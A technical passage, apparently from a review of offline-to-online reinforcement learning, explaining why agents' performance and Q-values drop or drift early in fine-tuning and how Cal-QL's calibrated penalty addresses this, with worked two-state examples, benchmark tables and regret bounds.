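Zhou and colleagues distinguish unlearning from forgetting. Unlearning is a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning, from which the agent may recover. Forgetting is damage to the pretrained policy or critic so severe that further online training can hardly repair it. On kitchen-partial, all three methods showed unlearning, but only CQL and IQL showed forgetting.

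In practice, whether a drop in performance gets called forgetting depends on how long one waits. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), which uses offline training as one stage of a longer online run, found that IQL-based fine-tuning lowered performance in most of the locomotion environments. This contradicts earlier studies in which IQL improved on the same kind of task after pretraining on D4RL data. When fine-tuning on Hopper, the one-legged robot, was extended to a million steps, performance dropped sharply at first, then recovered and finished above its starting level. A researcher who had stopped the run during the drop could easily have called it forgetting.

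Zhou and colleagues therefore also used KL divergence to measure how far each agent's policy moved from its pretrained version. They fine-tuned agents without offline data for 50,000 steps in six environments and tested them every 2,000 steps. They compared CQL and Cal-QL with their own method, Warm-Start RL (WSRL), which begins with a rollout warm-up of 5,000 steps. Performance dipped with all three methods, but WSRL recovered much faster. In the states that the agents visited online, WSRL's policy stayed close to the pretrained one, while the CQL and Cal-QL policies moved much further away. In the offline dataset's states, all three policies generally drifted from their starting point.

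Researchers can compute the divergence during the drop, without waiting to see whether the agent recovers. However, a policy that improves must also move away from its old version, so the divergence can suggest forgetting when the performance curve does not. Cal-QL's policy, for example, moved a long way in these tests, although its recovery on kitchen-partial counts as unlearning without forgetting.

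### Why some drop may be unavoidable

Zhou and colleagues argue that no method that discards the offline data can avoid an initial drop in performance in every environment and with every dataset. Their example is a task whose sparse reward varies arbitrarily with the action, so an action that earns the full reward may be right next to one that earns nothing. The agent has to change its policy to improve, but even a tiny change can destroy its return. The offline data may not include the neighbouring actions, so the agent cannot determine in advance which changes are safe.

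The argument applies only to agents that change their policy, since a frozen policy would never get worse. Because it is a worst-case argument, it doesn't give the size of the unavoidable drop on any benchmark, and it doesn't justify a drop on AntMaze or Kitchen that another method avoids. Its practical use is in setting a realistic goal of a shallow drop and quick recovery, rather than no drop.

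### How deep the drop is

The broadest measurements come from Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They pretrained agents with Cal-QL, ReBRAC and behaviour cloning on 21 datasets, giving 63 settings with ten seeds each, then fine-tuned the agents with SAC or TD3 for 500,000 steps. They measured the performance drop as the gap between the lowest score during fine-tuning and either the pretrained policy's score or the dataset's average return, whichever was higher.

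In 32 of the settings, the pretrained policy clearly beat the dataset, so the measure is simply the largest fall from the starting score. The averages below use a scale on which an expert scores about 1:

| Fine-tuning method | Largest drop in the first 50,000 steps | Largest drop in 500,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online data only | 0.352 | 0.399 |
| With rollout warm-up | 0.328 | 0.394 |
| With 50% offline data | 0.293 | 0.376 |
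| With the offline method's regularisation | 0.162 | 0.199 |
| With regularisation and 50% offline data | 0.072 | 0.124 |

With online data only, nearly nine tenths of the average drop happened in the first tenth of training. Adding offline data made a modest difference by itself, but more than halved the early drop when the agent also kept the regularisation from its offline method. This fits the experiments of Cho and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues, who saw large benefits from offline data in agents still running their offline algorithm.

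Individual outcomes varied widely around the averages. With online data only, the standard deviation of the early drop is 0.344, almost as large as the mean, so some agents lost little of what they had learned and others lost most of it.

The measure is less useful for the other settings. In 23 of them, the pretrained policy was worse than the dataset, and the average "drop" with online data only was 0.688 in the first 50,000 steps. This drop is measured from the dataset's return, so much of it may have existed before fine-tuning began. In the remaining eight settings, where the policy and dataset performed about equally well, the average drop was 0.083 over 50,000 steps and 0.043 over 500,000. The lowest score in a run can't rise as the run gets longer, so the drop can't shrink, and the two averages can't come from exactly the same evaluations. Small differences between the early and late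 figures therefore deserve little weight.

### How long recovery takes

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how long the drop lasts. Its method, HiP3, learns a model of the environment, pretrains a pool of policies with different levels of caution, and chooses among them at each online step. It does not keep the offline dataset. The recovery tests used HalfCheetah and Hopper with two datasets each, on the original tasks and on altered versions with different gravity, friction, noise and rewards. Three seeds per combination gave 24 runs.

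Recovery time was the number of online steps until the first checkpoint at which the agent was back at its starting score. The median was 12,000 steps. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps and all of them within 38,000. The robot made a large difference:

| Robot and dataset | Drop, original task | Median recovery, original task | Drop, altered task | Median recovery, altered task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
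| HalfCheetah, random | 1.2 | 8,000 steps | 8.3 | 7,000 steps |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 1.4 | 11,000 steps | 7.6 | 9,000 steps |
| Hopper, random | 12.1 | 24,000 steps | 14.6 | 26,000 steps |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 16.7 | 18,000 steps | 20.4 | 17,000 steps |

Changing the task made the drop larger in every row but hardly affected the recovery time. Hopper had a larger drop than HalfCheetah and took longer to recover. This may be because Hopper's episode ends when the robot falls over, so it can lose all of the remaining reward through one bad movement.

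These recovery times are probably shorter than those of most other methods. HiP3 makes 15 gradient updates per environment step and also trains on transitions simulated by its learned model, so it learns more from each real step. The definition is also lenient, because a single lucky checkpoint counts as recovery.

A small drop doesn't necessarily mean a better method, because an agent with a low score can't drop far. On the original tasks, Cal-QL's average drop was 3.4, compared with 7.9 for HiP3. But after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on the Hopper random dataset, Cal-QL scored 12.7 and HiP3 scored 105.7.

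The median recovery time of 12,000 steps would take 20 minutes on the real robot arm in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, which acts ten times a second. During that time, the robot may perform worse than it did before fine-tuning. The HiP3 study suggests keeping the offline policy available as a fallback during this period, or delaying aggressive updates.

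## Why do the values drift?

Average Q-values jumped in Nakamoto and colleagues' CQL run and fell in the experiments without offline data, but the success rate dropped in both. Online training corrects some values well before others, so a policy can get worse even when every update makes a value more accurate.

### A scale error can make a bad action look good

Nakamoto and colleagues trace CQL's early drop in performance to learned values far below the return of any real policy. During exploration, the agent tries some actions that are worse than those its pretrained policy would take, but their true returns can still exceed the critic's values for the better actions. Once the critic learns those returns, it ranks the worse actions highest.

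An example with two states and no discounting shows how the values drift. In state $s$, action $b$ ends the episode with a reward of 0.4. Action $a$ earns nothing and leads to $s'$, where the policy's action earns 0.8 and another action earns 0.2. Both actions at $s'$ end the episode. The pretrained policy takes $a$ and collects 0.8. The pretrained critic gives 0.2 to $a$ and to the policy's action at $s'$, and 0.1 to $b$. It ranks the actions at $s$ correctly, but these values are only a quarter of the true returns.

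Suppose the agent tries both actions in $s$ and the algorithm updates the critic on those two transitions. Since $b$ ends the episode, its target is just the reward, 0.4. The target for $a$ is the critic's value at $s'$, which is still 0.2.

| Action | True value | Pretrained critic | After updates at $s$ | After an update at $s'$, then at $s$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $b$ at $s$ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
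| $a$ at $s$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Policy's action at $s'$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The policy switches to $b$ and its return falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Both actions at $s$ now have a TD error of zero, and the value of $b$ is correct. The remaining error is in the value at $s'$, which the updates have not changed.

The policy recovers only if the buffer contains transitions from $s'$ and the algorithm trains on them. An agent that keeps its offline dataset probably has some of these transitions. Because $b$ ends the episode before $s'$, an agent that has discarded the dataset depends on what it collected before switching to $b$, or on occasionally taking $a$ by chance.

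Even with the right transitions, the correction takes time, because each round of updates moves it back one step. If ten more states lay between $s$ and $s'$, the value of $a$ would need twelve rounds to reach 0.8, while $b$ would still need only one. This delay fits the temporary drop in Nakamoto and colleagues' run, which kept the offline data. It also suggests that tasks with a single distant reward are especially prone to such drops.

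Overestimating an action's value does less lasting harm than underestimating it, because the agent tends to try overrated actions and correct their values from the results, but may leave underrated actions untried for a long time.

Nakamoto and colleagues tested the explanation by varying the dataset in a medium-sized AntMaze. The narrow dataset came from a scripted controller that always walked from one fixed start to one fixed goal. CQL's pretrained values on this dataset were much too low. When fine-tuning began, performance fell as the values rose, and it did not recover. With the diverse D4RL dataset, the values needed no correction, and CQL fine-tuned about as well as Cal-QL.

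A narrow dataset also leaves more of the maze unfamiliar, so this comparison alone can't show that the scale of the values is the cause. Cal-QL provides stronger evidence. It stops the penalty from pushing values too low, and it showed no drop when it moved online after training on the same narrow data.

### The downward spiral

In the example, $b$ overtakes $a$ because its value rises. The ranking can also change because the values of good actions fall. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* proposes such a process, the "downward spiral", for agents that train only on online data. Zhou and colleagues describe these steps:

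1. The pretrained policy acts and reaches state-action pairs that the dataset hardly covers.
2. To compute a target for such a pair, the algorithm queries the critic at the next state and action, which are also unfamiliar.
3. Conservative pretraining has left low values there, so the target is too low.
4. The critic fits the target, and the underestimate moves to the pair that the agent actually visited.
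5. That pair's value enters the targets of earlier pairs, and the process repeats.

If the agent continues to train with CQL or Cal-QL, the penalty adds to the problem because it keeps lowering the values of actions that the agent has not tried. When the buffer holds only a few rollouts, the agent has not tried most actions.

A simple model shows how far small errors can accumulate. Let $e$ be the amount by which the critic underestimates the pairs it has just updated. The true values satisfy $Q^\pi(s,a) = r + \gamma\,Q^\pi(s',a')$ in a deterministic environment. If the critic is too low by $x$ at $(s',a')$, the target is therefore too low by $\gamma x$. Now assume that each queried next action sits a further $d$ below the level that the last round of updates produced, so that $x = e + d$. After the next round the error is

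$$e' = \gamma\,(e + d)$$

Setting $e' = e$ gives the level at which the error settles:

$$e^\star = \frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.1$, this is $0.099/0.01 = 9.9$, or 99 times the original gap. From any starting error $e_0$, the error after $n$ rounds is

$$e_n = e^\star + \gamma^n\,(e_0 - e^\star)$$

A critic that starts out accurate would underestimate values by 0.099 after one round, 0.95 after ten and 6.3 after a hundred. In each round, the critic fits its targets and the target network catches up, which takes many gradient steps.

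The size of the error depends heavily on the discount factor. Zhou and colleagues use 0.99 in simulation and 0.98 on their real robot. With a discount factor of 0.98, the same gap would produce an error that settles at 4.9, compared with 0.9 for a discount factor of 0.9.

Whether 9.9 is a large error depends on how much the values of different actions differ. In Zhou and colleagues' version of Kitchen, the agent loses 1 per step for each unfinished subtask, so its values can be as low as −400. Finishing one subtask a step later lowers the return by at most 1, so an error of 9.9 on some actions and not on others could easily reverse their order, even though 9.9 is small compared with 400.

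The spiral depends mostly on the assumption that the gap $d$ reopens after every round. If the queried values were instead too low by a fixed 0.1, the target would be too low by 0.099 and the error would stop growing. The gap could reopen if the actor keeps moving to new actions, if the conservative penalty keeps pushing untried actions down, or if the network extends each reduction to neighbouring actions. Once $d$ falls to zero, the model becomes $e' = \gamma e$ and the error halves about every 69 rounds. The end of an episode also limits the error, because the last target contains only a reward. Ten steps before the end, the error can't exceed 0.95.

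The same algebra can also produce overestimates. If the queried actions' values are $d$ above the updated value, the sign of $d$ changes and the critic settles at an overestimate of 9.9. An actor that seeks out high values makes overestimation more likely, while conservative pretraining makes underestimation more likely. CQL's penalty applies to unfamiliar actions in dataset states, so values in unfamiliar states depend on how the network extrapolates. Zhang and colleagues found that CQL usually overestimated the state-action pairs its policy collected, so a low target is plausible for CQL but not guaranteed.

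In the model, the online TD error can stay small during a large drift because each new target is close to the current value. If the critic starts out accurate, the two differ by at most 0.099, and the difference shrinks every round, even as the value error approaches 9.9. Zhou and colleagues found small TD errors on online data, which is consistent with the spiral but doesn't confirm it. They infer the low targets indirectly, from how conservative methods train the critic.

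In Cho and colleagues' experiments, the size of the critic's changes from update to update did not match the collapses. This is weaker evidence against the explanation above than it first appears, because a long series of small changes in the same direction would hardly register on that measure.

Cho and colleagues found that penalizing the softmax divergence between the old and new critics slowed the shift without preventing the collapse, which is harder to explain by the spiral alone. The penalty ignores a fall in value that all actions in a state share, but such a fall would leave the policy unchanged too. The spiral does harm only if it lowers the values of some actions more than others. If the policy's action is truly worth 10 and an alternative 8, and only the first is affected by the spiral, its estimated value falls below the alternative's after 23 rounds. The softmax penalty should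 resist that reversal, so its failure to prevent the collapse is evidence that more than the spiral is involved.

### Interference between states

In a table of values, an update to one entry leaves the others alone. In a neural network, all state-action pairs share the same weights. A gradient step on a pair $(s,a)$ with target $y$ also changes the value of another pair $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$, by roughly

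$$\Delta Q_\theta(\tilde s,\tilde a) \approx \kappa\,\big(y - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)\;\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)\cdot\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(\tilde s,\tilde a)$$

where $\kappa$ is the step size. The dot product measures how far the two pairs depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is zero, the second value stays put. If the second gradient points the same way as the first and is half as long, the second value moves half as far. A fall of 9.9 at the first pair would then pull the second down by about 5, even if its true value had not changed.

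This side effect is called interference. It is often useful because generalising to new states depends on the same process. It becomes harmful when the second pair no longer appears in the training batches, since no later update will undo the change.

When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on Kitchen without offline data, the average Q-value on the offline data still changed and the TD error there grew. A tabular Q-function would not have changed at state-action pairs that training never visited, so shared weights must have caused at least part of the change. The policy may account for some of the rest, because the targets on the offline data depend on its current actions, which had also changed.

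Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) ran a more controlled test in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They extended the experiment in which one agent acts and a second, passive agent learns from its data, mostly using Atari games and Double DQN, a method that learns only a critic and takes the action with the highest estimated value. The passive agent generally did much worse than the acting one, as in the earlier study on Hopper.

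In a variant called the forked tandem, one agent trained for part of its budget and was then copied. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on those games, playing only in tests itself. The copy had started with exactly the policy that generated the data, so its training distribution matched its own behaviour as closely as possible. Its performance still declined rapidly in all but the easiest games.

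Ostrovski and colleagues then removed suspected causes one at a time:

- They trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets. The overestimation disappeared, but most of the performance gap remained.
- They replaced the usual Double DQN update in the forked tandem with SARSA, which evaluates the actions that the frozen agent actually took. Performance collapsed just as badly.
- They removed bootstrapping altogether and fitted the critic to observed returns. The same failure appeared.

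In the last two tests, the critic became accurate on the data but had large errors on actions that the frozen policy rarely took. Some of those errors were overestimates, and a single overestimate can mislead a policy that picks the highest-valued action. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the network's extrapolation from a fixed distribution, and that bootstrapping amplifies the problem. The spiral therefore can't fully explain the drift, because a critic can lose its correct ranking of actions even without bootstrapped targets.

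How much of its network the passive agent could train also mattered. Ostrovski and colleagues shared the first few of five layers between the two agents and let only the active agent train them. The more layers the agents shared, the better the passive agent did, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the output layer. This is consistent with interference, but the evidence is circumstantial because they did not measure the overlap between gradients, which they left to future work.

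The parallel with fine-tuning is also limited, because a fine-tuned agent acts on its own errors and can correct them. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent 10–20% of its own data, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished. An agent that trains entirely on its own data should be fairly safe on the actions it keeps choosing, but it is at risk in states and actions that it has stopped visiting and later needs again.

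The evidence on network width is mixed. In small control problems such as CartPole, Ostrovski and colleagues found that wider networks had a smaller gap, perhaps because they are less prone to treat rare actions like common ones. Cho and colleagues found that the critic's width had no consistent effect on the early collapse in fine-tuning without offline data. If interference were the main cause on those tasks, greater width should help more reliably.

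### Why the values rose in one study and fell in another

The most important difference between the two studies is that Nakamoto and colleagues kept offline data in the batches, while Zhou and colleagues' critics had to adjust using a small number of recent rollouts.

Under the error model, the values can rise or fall. When $d = 0.1$, a critic that starts with an underestimate of 20 rises towards an underestimate of 9.9, while an accurate critic falls towards the same level. The starting error determines the initial direction, and $d$ determines where the values end up. When the batches include offline data, many targets query state-action pairs that the critic keeps fitting, so $d$ should be small, and values that start much too low will rise most of the way to the true values. Without the offline data, more of the targets query poorly fitted pairs, so $d$ can stay large and the values can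 fall even if they started at a sensible level.

CQL's penalty, which lowers the values of some actions and raises the values of others, may add to the upward movement. During offline training, these two sets of actions can be quite different. When the agent collects its own data, they become similar, and the two halves of the penalty largely cancel. The values that offline training held down can then rise, even though the penalty is still in the loss.

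The same reasoning explains why Cal-QL's values also fell in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Calibrating the scale offline reduces the starting error $e_0$, whose influence already shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each round, but it does not remove a gap that recurs at unfamiliar state-action pairs.

This account fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it by switching retention on and off in Nakamoto and colleagues' original task while tracking the values on both kinds of data. The model also does little to explain the speed of the change. The observed jump was abrupt, but in the model an error of 20 with $d = 0.1$ would shrink by only 0.1 in the first round. Rewards at the end of an episode, which bypass the critic's estimates, could produce a faster correction.

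### IQL drifts without a conservative penalty

IQL is a useful test of the pessimism explanation. Zhou and colleagues call it "not conservative at all", yet its values fell on kitchen-partial and its policy collapsed. The usual account of the spiral does not apply directly to IQL, because IQL computes its targets without evaluating unfamiliar actions, so only the next state can be unfamiliar.

The use of two critics may be one reason the values are low. Zhou and colleagues' version of IQL trains $V$ on the smaller of the critics' two estimates, which agree well on the data and less well elsewhere. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smaller estimate is on average $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$ too low. A $\sigma$ of 0.18 would produce the gap of 0.1 in the error model. IQL's asymmetric loss pushes $V$ upwards, towards the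 values of the better actions, so the direction of the net effect is uncertain.

Another source lies in what IQL's critic estimates. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, point out that its values belong to the behaviour policy or to an unknown policy, while an online method needs the values of the policy it is training. The two-state example shows that this can matter even when the fit is perfect. Suppose the behaviour policy takes the good action at $s'$ in only one visit out of ten. The average return from $s'$ is then $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$. IQL's estimate depends on its setting $\tau$:

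| Setting | Value of $a$ at $s$ | Compared with $b$ at 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\tau = 0.5$ (plain average) | 0.26 | Worse |
| $\tau = 0.7$ (Zhou and colleagues' setting for Kitchen) | 0.32 | Worse |
| $\tau = 0.9$ (their setting for AntMaze) | 0.50 | Better |
| Policy that always takes the good action | 0.80 | Better |

At $\tau = 0.7$, a critic with no penalty and no fitting error ranks $b$ above $a$. That ranking is wrong for a policy that has learned to take the good action at $s'$.

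Li and colleagues extend this argument to methods without an explicit penalty. The behaviour policy's values can't exceed those of the best policy, and datasets with sparse rewards consist largely of failed or mediocre attempts. Bootstrapping spreads those low returns backwards, so the critic becomes pessimistic. The argument is weaker for methods whose targets use the learned policy's next actions, because their critics are trained to estimate that policy's values. Li and colleagues present the argument as an assumption, and their experiments do not isolate it.

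*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) adds that the mismatch remains even if the starting policy is nearly optimal. Offline data support an estimate of that policy's values, but fine-tuning has to learn the values of the policy it eventually produces, so on this view some drift is a necessary part of training the critic.

If the values drift because the critic is still estimating the values of an outdated policy, they should rise as the policy improves, but IQL's values fell before they recovered. Part of that fall could be accurate, because a policy's true values go down when it gets worse, and a good critic's estimates should go down too. The average can also fall without any change in the critic, because Zhou and colleagues computed it on online data and a failing robot visits worse states. Their curves show that the values recovered only after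 the policy had lost performance, but not whether the values or the performance began to fall first.

Pessimism can explain much of what happens to CQL, but IQL's collapse must have at least one other cause. Interference remains a candidate for IQL as well as CQL, because it can occur without a penalty or a mismatch between policies. The actor may also contribute, since Cho and colleagues reduced IQL's early drop on two tasks by keeping its policy close to the pretrained one.

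### How the direction depends on the pretraining method

Luo and colleagues sort the problems of offline methods into two kinds. An evaluation mismatch occurs when the online algorithm computes values by a different rule than the offline algorithm, and an improvement mismatch occurs when it updates the policy by a different rule.

CQL followed by SAC is their main case of an evaluation mismatch. SAC has no conservative penalty, so after the switch the critic has to fit a different, higher function, and its values often rise sharply. In a benchmark, Nakamoto and colleagues pretrained with CQL and then fine-tuned with either CQL or SAC, using offline data in both cases. On kitchen-partial, the score went from 71 to 75 with CQL and from 71 to 0 with SAC. Over all 11 tasks, the average rose from 42 to 71 with CQL and fell from 42 to 29 with SAC. But on the medium AntMaze with diverse data, SAC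 improved the score from 64 to 98.

TD3+BC and AWAC mainly have an improvement mismatch. Their actors are trained to match the data as well as to maximise the critic's value, so the action with the highest Q-value need not be the policy's most likely action. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, a dataset action of 0 and a critic whose value rises by 2 per unit of action, a TD3+BC actor maximises $2a - a^2$ and settles at $a = 1$. If the online algorithm drops the squared term, the actor moves towards the edge of the allowed range, even though the critic has not changed. The values drift afterwards, once the agent has tried the new actions. IQL has both mismatches, since its critic does not evaluate the learned policy and its actor imitates weighted dataset actions.

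The training objectives suggest the following tendencies. They are expectations, and the measured direction can differ between tasks.

| Pretraining | What the critic estimates | Likely movement online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CQL | The learned policy's value, pushed down for unfamiliar actions | Up where values are too low; down if targets query penalised actions |
| Cal-QL | The same, with a floor under the penalty | A smaller rise; a fall remains possible |
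| ReBRAC | Return minus penalties for leaving the data | Up, if the online algorithm drops the penalties |
| TD3+BC | The learned policy's value, with no penalty in the critic | No fixed direction; depends on where the actor moves |
| IQL | A value between the behaviour policy's average and its best actions | Up as the policy improves; down if unfamiliar states have low values |

Values can also drift too slowly. In *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a critic with Cal-QL on halfcheetah-medium and mapped its errors before and after fine-tuning. After 500,000 online steps, the critic still underestimated state-action pairs outside the offline data. A critic taken from early in online SAC training, when the agent scored only 12, did not develop this pattern.

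The persistence fits the two-state example, in which the agent seldom tries actions it undervalues. But Xiao and colleagues measured the errors against the critic of a fully trained SAC agent, not against observed returns. That agent had a better policy, so some of the apparent underestimation may reflect the difference between the two policies.

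## Can offline training leave the values at the right scale?

CQL's performance drops early in online training because its values start far below the return of any real policy. Nakamoto and colleagues built Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) on top of CQL to correct this before the agent goes online. Cal-QL keeps CQL's penalty but stops it from pushing a value below a floor, usually the return that the behaviour policy earned from the same state.

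### What "calibrated" means here

Let $\mu$ be a reference policy whose true value $V^\mu(s)$ is easy to estimate. A critic for policy $\pi$ is calibrated with respect to $\mu$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big] \ \ge\ V^\mu(s) \qquad \text{for every state } s \text{ in the dataset}$$

This is only a lower limit. In a task where the best return is 1, a critic that outputs 1,000 everywhere satisfies it. CQL's penalty supplies the upper limit, so Cal-QL aims for

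$$V^\mu(s) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big] \ \le\ V^\pi(s)$$

If the reference policy is nearly as good as the learned one, this range is narrow and almost determines the scale. If the reference policy acts at random, the range can be so wide that it hardly constrains the scale. This kind of calibration is different from Bellman calibration.

Under this definition, a worse action can overtake the policy's estimated value only if its true return exceeds $V^\mu(s)$. The policy may still get worse, but it should not switch to something worse than the reference policy.

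### One change to the penalty

Cal-QL replaces the critic's value in the first half of CQL's penalty with the larger of that value and the reference value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\big[\max\big(Q_\theta(s,a),\, V^\mu(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]$$

The TD loss and the penalty's weight $\alpha$ are unchanged, so the method adds no new setting to tune. Where $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is below $V^\mu(s)$, the maximum no longer depends on the critic, so the gradient that lowers the value disappears. The penalty's other term still raises the values of dataset actions.

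Suppose the critic is a table and the current policy takes some action 90% of the time, while the dataset contains it 50% of the time. CQL lowers this action's value with a net weight of $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. Cal-QL does the same when the value is above the floor. Below the floor, the 0.9 drops out, so the penalty raises the value with a weight of 0.5. If the action never appears in the dataset, no term of the loss raises its value directly.

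The floor therefore limits only the penalty, and a low Bellman target or interference between states can still push the critic's values below it. Nakamoto and colleagues argue that the bound holds for a table of values when $\alpha$ is large. For neural networks, they report only that the critic met the condition on average over the dataset's states. Their code also lowers the values of random actions without a floor, which fits a definition that covers only the policy's own actions.

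### The two-state example with a floor

In the earlier example, the CQL critic undervalued action $a$, which leads to $s'$, so the policy switched to $b$ once the critic learned $b$'s reward of 0.4. The two actions at $s'$ earn 0.8 and 0.2.

If the behaviour policy picks each action half the time, its value is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$ at $s'$ and $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.45$ at $s$. Suppose Cal-QL leaves the values of the policy's actions exactly at these lower bounds and still undervalues $b$ at 0.1.

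| Action | True value | CQL at the switch | CQL after updates at $s$ | Cal-QL at the switch | Cal-QL after updates at $s$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $b$ at $s$ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| $a$ at $s$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Policy's action at $s'$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The target for $a$ is the critic's value at $s'$, so the estimate for $a$ rises from 0.45 to 0.5 and stays above the estimate for $b$. The Cal-QL critic's estimate is still 0.3 too low, but the policy keeps choosing $a$ and reaching $s'$, so it collects the transitions that correct the remaining error.

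With a weaker behaviour policy, the floors would be too low to prevent the switch. If that policy took the good action at $s'$ in only one visit out of ten, the floors would be 0.26 at $s'$ and 0.33 at $s$. After the updates at $s$, $a$ would be valued at 0.26 and $b$ at 0.4, so the policy would switch to $b$, as it did with CQL.

### Where the reference values come from

Nakamoto and colleagues use the behaviour policy as the reference because the dataset already contains its returns. For a state at step $t$ of a recorded trajectory that ends at step $T$, the floor is the return observed from there on:

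$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

This sum doesn't use a critic, so it has no bootstrapping error. It is noisy, though, because it comes from a single trajectory. In the example, a recording that passes through $s'$ has a return of either 0.8 or 0.2, never their average, 0.5. If the critic's value is 0.5, recordings with a return of 0.8 switch the downward push off, and recordings with a return of 0.2 leave it on. The floor is therefore gradual, because more recordings switch the push off as the critic's value falls.

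Nakamoto and colleagues tested whether such errors matter by training a network on Kitchen to predict the observed returns and using its output as the floor. Fine-tuning performance hardly changed.

Observed returns are unsuitable when a recording stops before the task does, as in the locomotion datasets. If a robot receives a reward of 1 per step indefinitely, the true value is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, but the observed return ten steps before the recording stops is about 9.6. For these tasks, Nakamoto and colleagues fitted a separate critic with SARSA, which reintroduces bootstrapping but only with actions from the dataset.

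Calibration brought no benefit across 15 locomotion datasets. CQL improved from 0.66 to 0.96, on a scale where an expert scores about 1, and Cal-QL improved from 0.60 to 0.90. CQL also had lower regret, a measure of the performance lost during fine-tuning, at 0.12 compared with 0.17 for Cal-QL. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou and colleagues left Cal-QL out of their locomotion experiments because they lacked usable returns, and pretrained with CQL instead.

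### Two sources of regret

In theory, regret is the sum over $K$ rounds of online training of the gap between the best policy's value and the current policy's value. Nakamoto and colleagues add and subtract the critic's highest value in the starting state $s_0$:

$$\text{Reg}(K) = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[V^\star(s_0) - \max_a Q^k(s_0,a)\big]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q^k(s_0,a) - V^{\pi^k}(s_0)\big]}_{\text{overestimation}}$$

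Here $V^\star$ is the value of the best policy, $Q^k$ is the critic in round $k$, and $\pi^k$ always takes that critic's highest-valued action.

The two-state example gives these terms for a single round:

| Critic and moment | Miscalibration | Overestimation | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CQL at the switch | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | 0 |
| CQL after updates at $s$ | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 0.4 |
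| Cal-QL after updates at $s$ | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | 0 |

Low values are harmless while the policy is good, because the negative overestimation cancels the miscalibration. They become harmful when the critic's highest value is for a bad action and is accurate for that action.

A calibrated critic's highest value is at least $V^\mu(s_0)$, so the miscalibration in each round is at most $V^\star(s_0) - V^\mu(s_0)$. Conservatism keeps overestimation small. Raising the values reduces miscalibration but increases overestimation.

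### The Hybrid RL bound

The regret analysis builds on Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, who studied agents that use an offline dataset and online interaction together, without pretraining or pessimism. Their algorithm, Hy-Q, repeats two steps:

1. Act greedily on the current Q-function and record one new transition for each time step of the episode.
2. Refit the Q-function to its Bellman targets by least squares, working backwards from the last time step, on the offline data and all the online data so far.

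The offline dataset has as many transitions per time step as the agent will collect in the whole run, so its influence on the regression never fades. For any comparison policy $\pi^e$, Song and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V^{\pi^e} - V^{\pi^t}\big) = \tilde O\Big(\max\{C_{\pi^e}, 1\}\; V_{\max}\, H \sqrt{d\,T \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}\Big)$$

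The notation $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $V_{\max}$ the largest possible return and $|\mathcal{F}|$ the number of candidate Q-functions. The bilinear rank $d$ is roughly the number of independent ways the Bellman errors can vary as the policy changes. The total gap grows with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average gap per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

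The transfer coefficient $C_\pi$ describes how well the dataset covers a policy:

$$C_\pi = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d_h^\pi}\big[\mathcal{T} f_{h+1}(s,a) - f_h(s,a)\big]}{\sqrt{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \nu_h}\big[(\mathcal{T} f_{h+1}(s,a) - f_h(s,a))^2\big]}}$$

Here $\mathcal{T} f_{h+1}$ is the expected Bellman target, $d_h^\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions the policy visits at step $h$, and $\nu_h$ is the offline distribution. If the maximum is negative, the coefficient is 0. The ratio compares the error on the states and actions the policy visits with the error on the data. If a candidate function can fit the data perfectly and still be too low where the policy goes, the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing for that policy.

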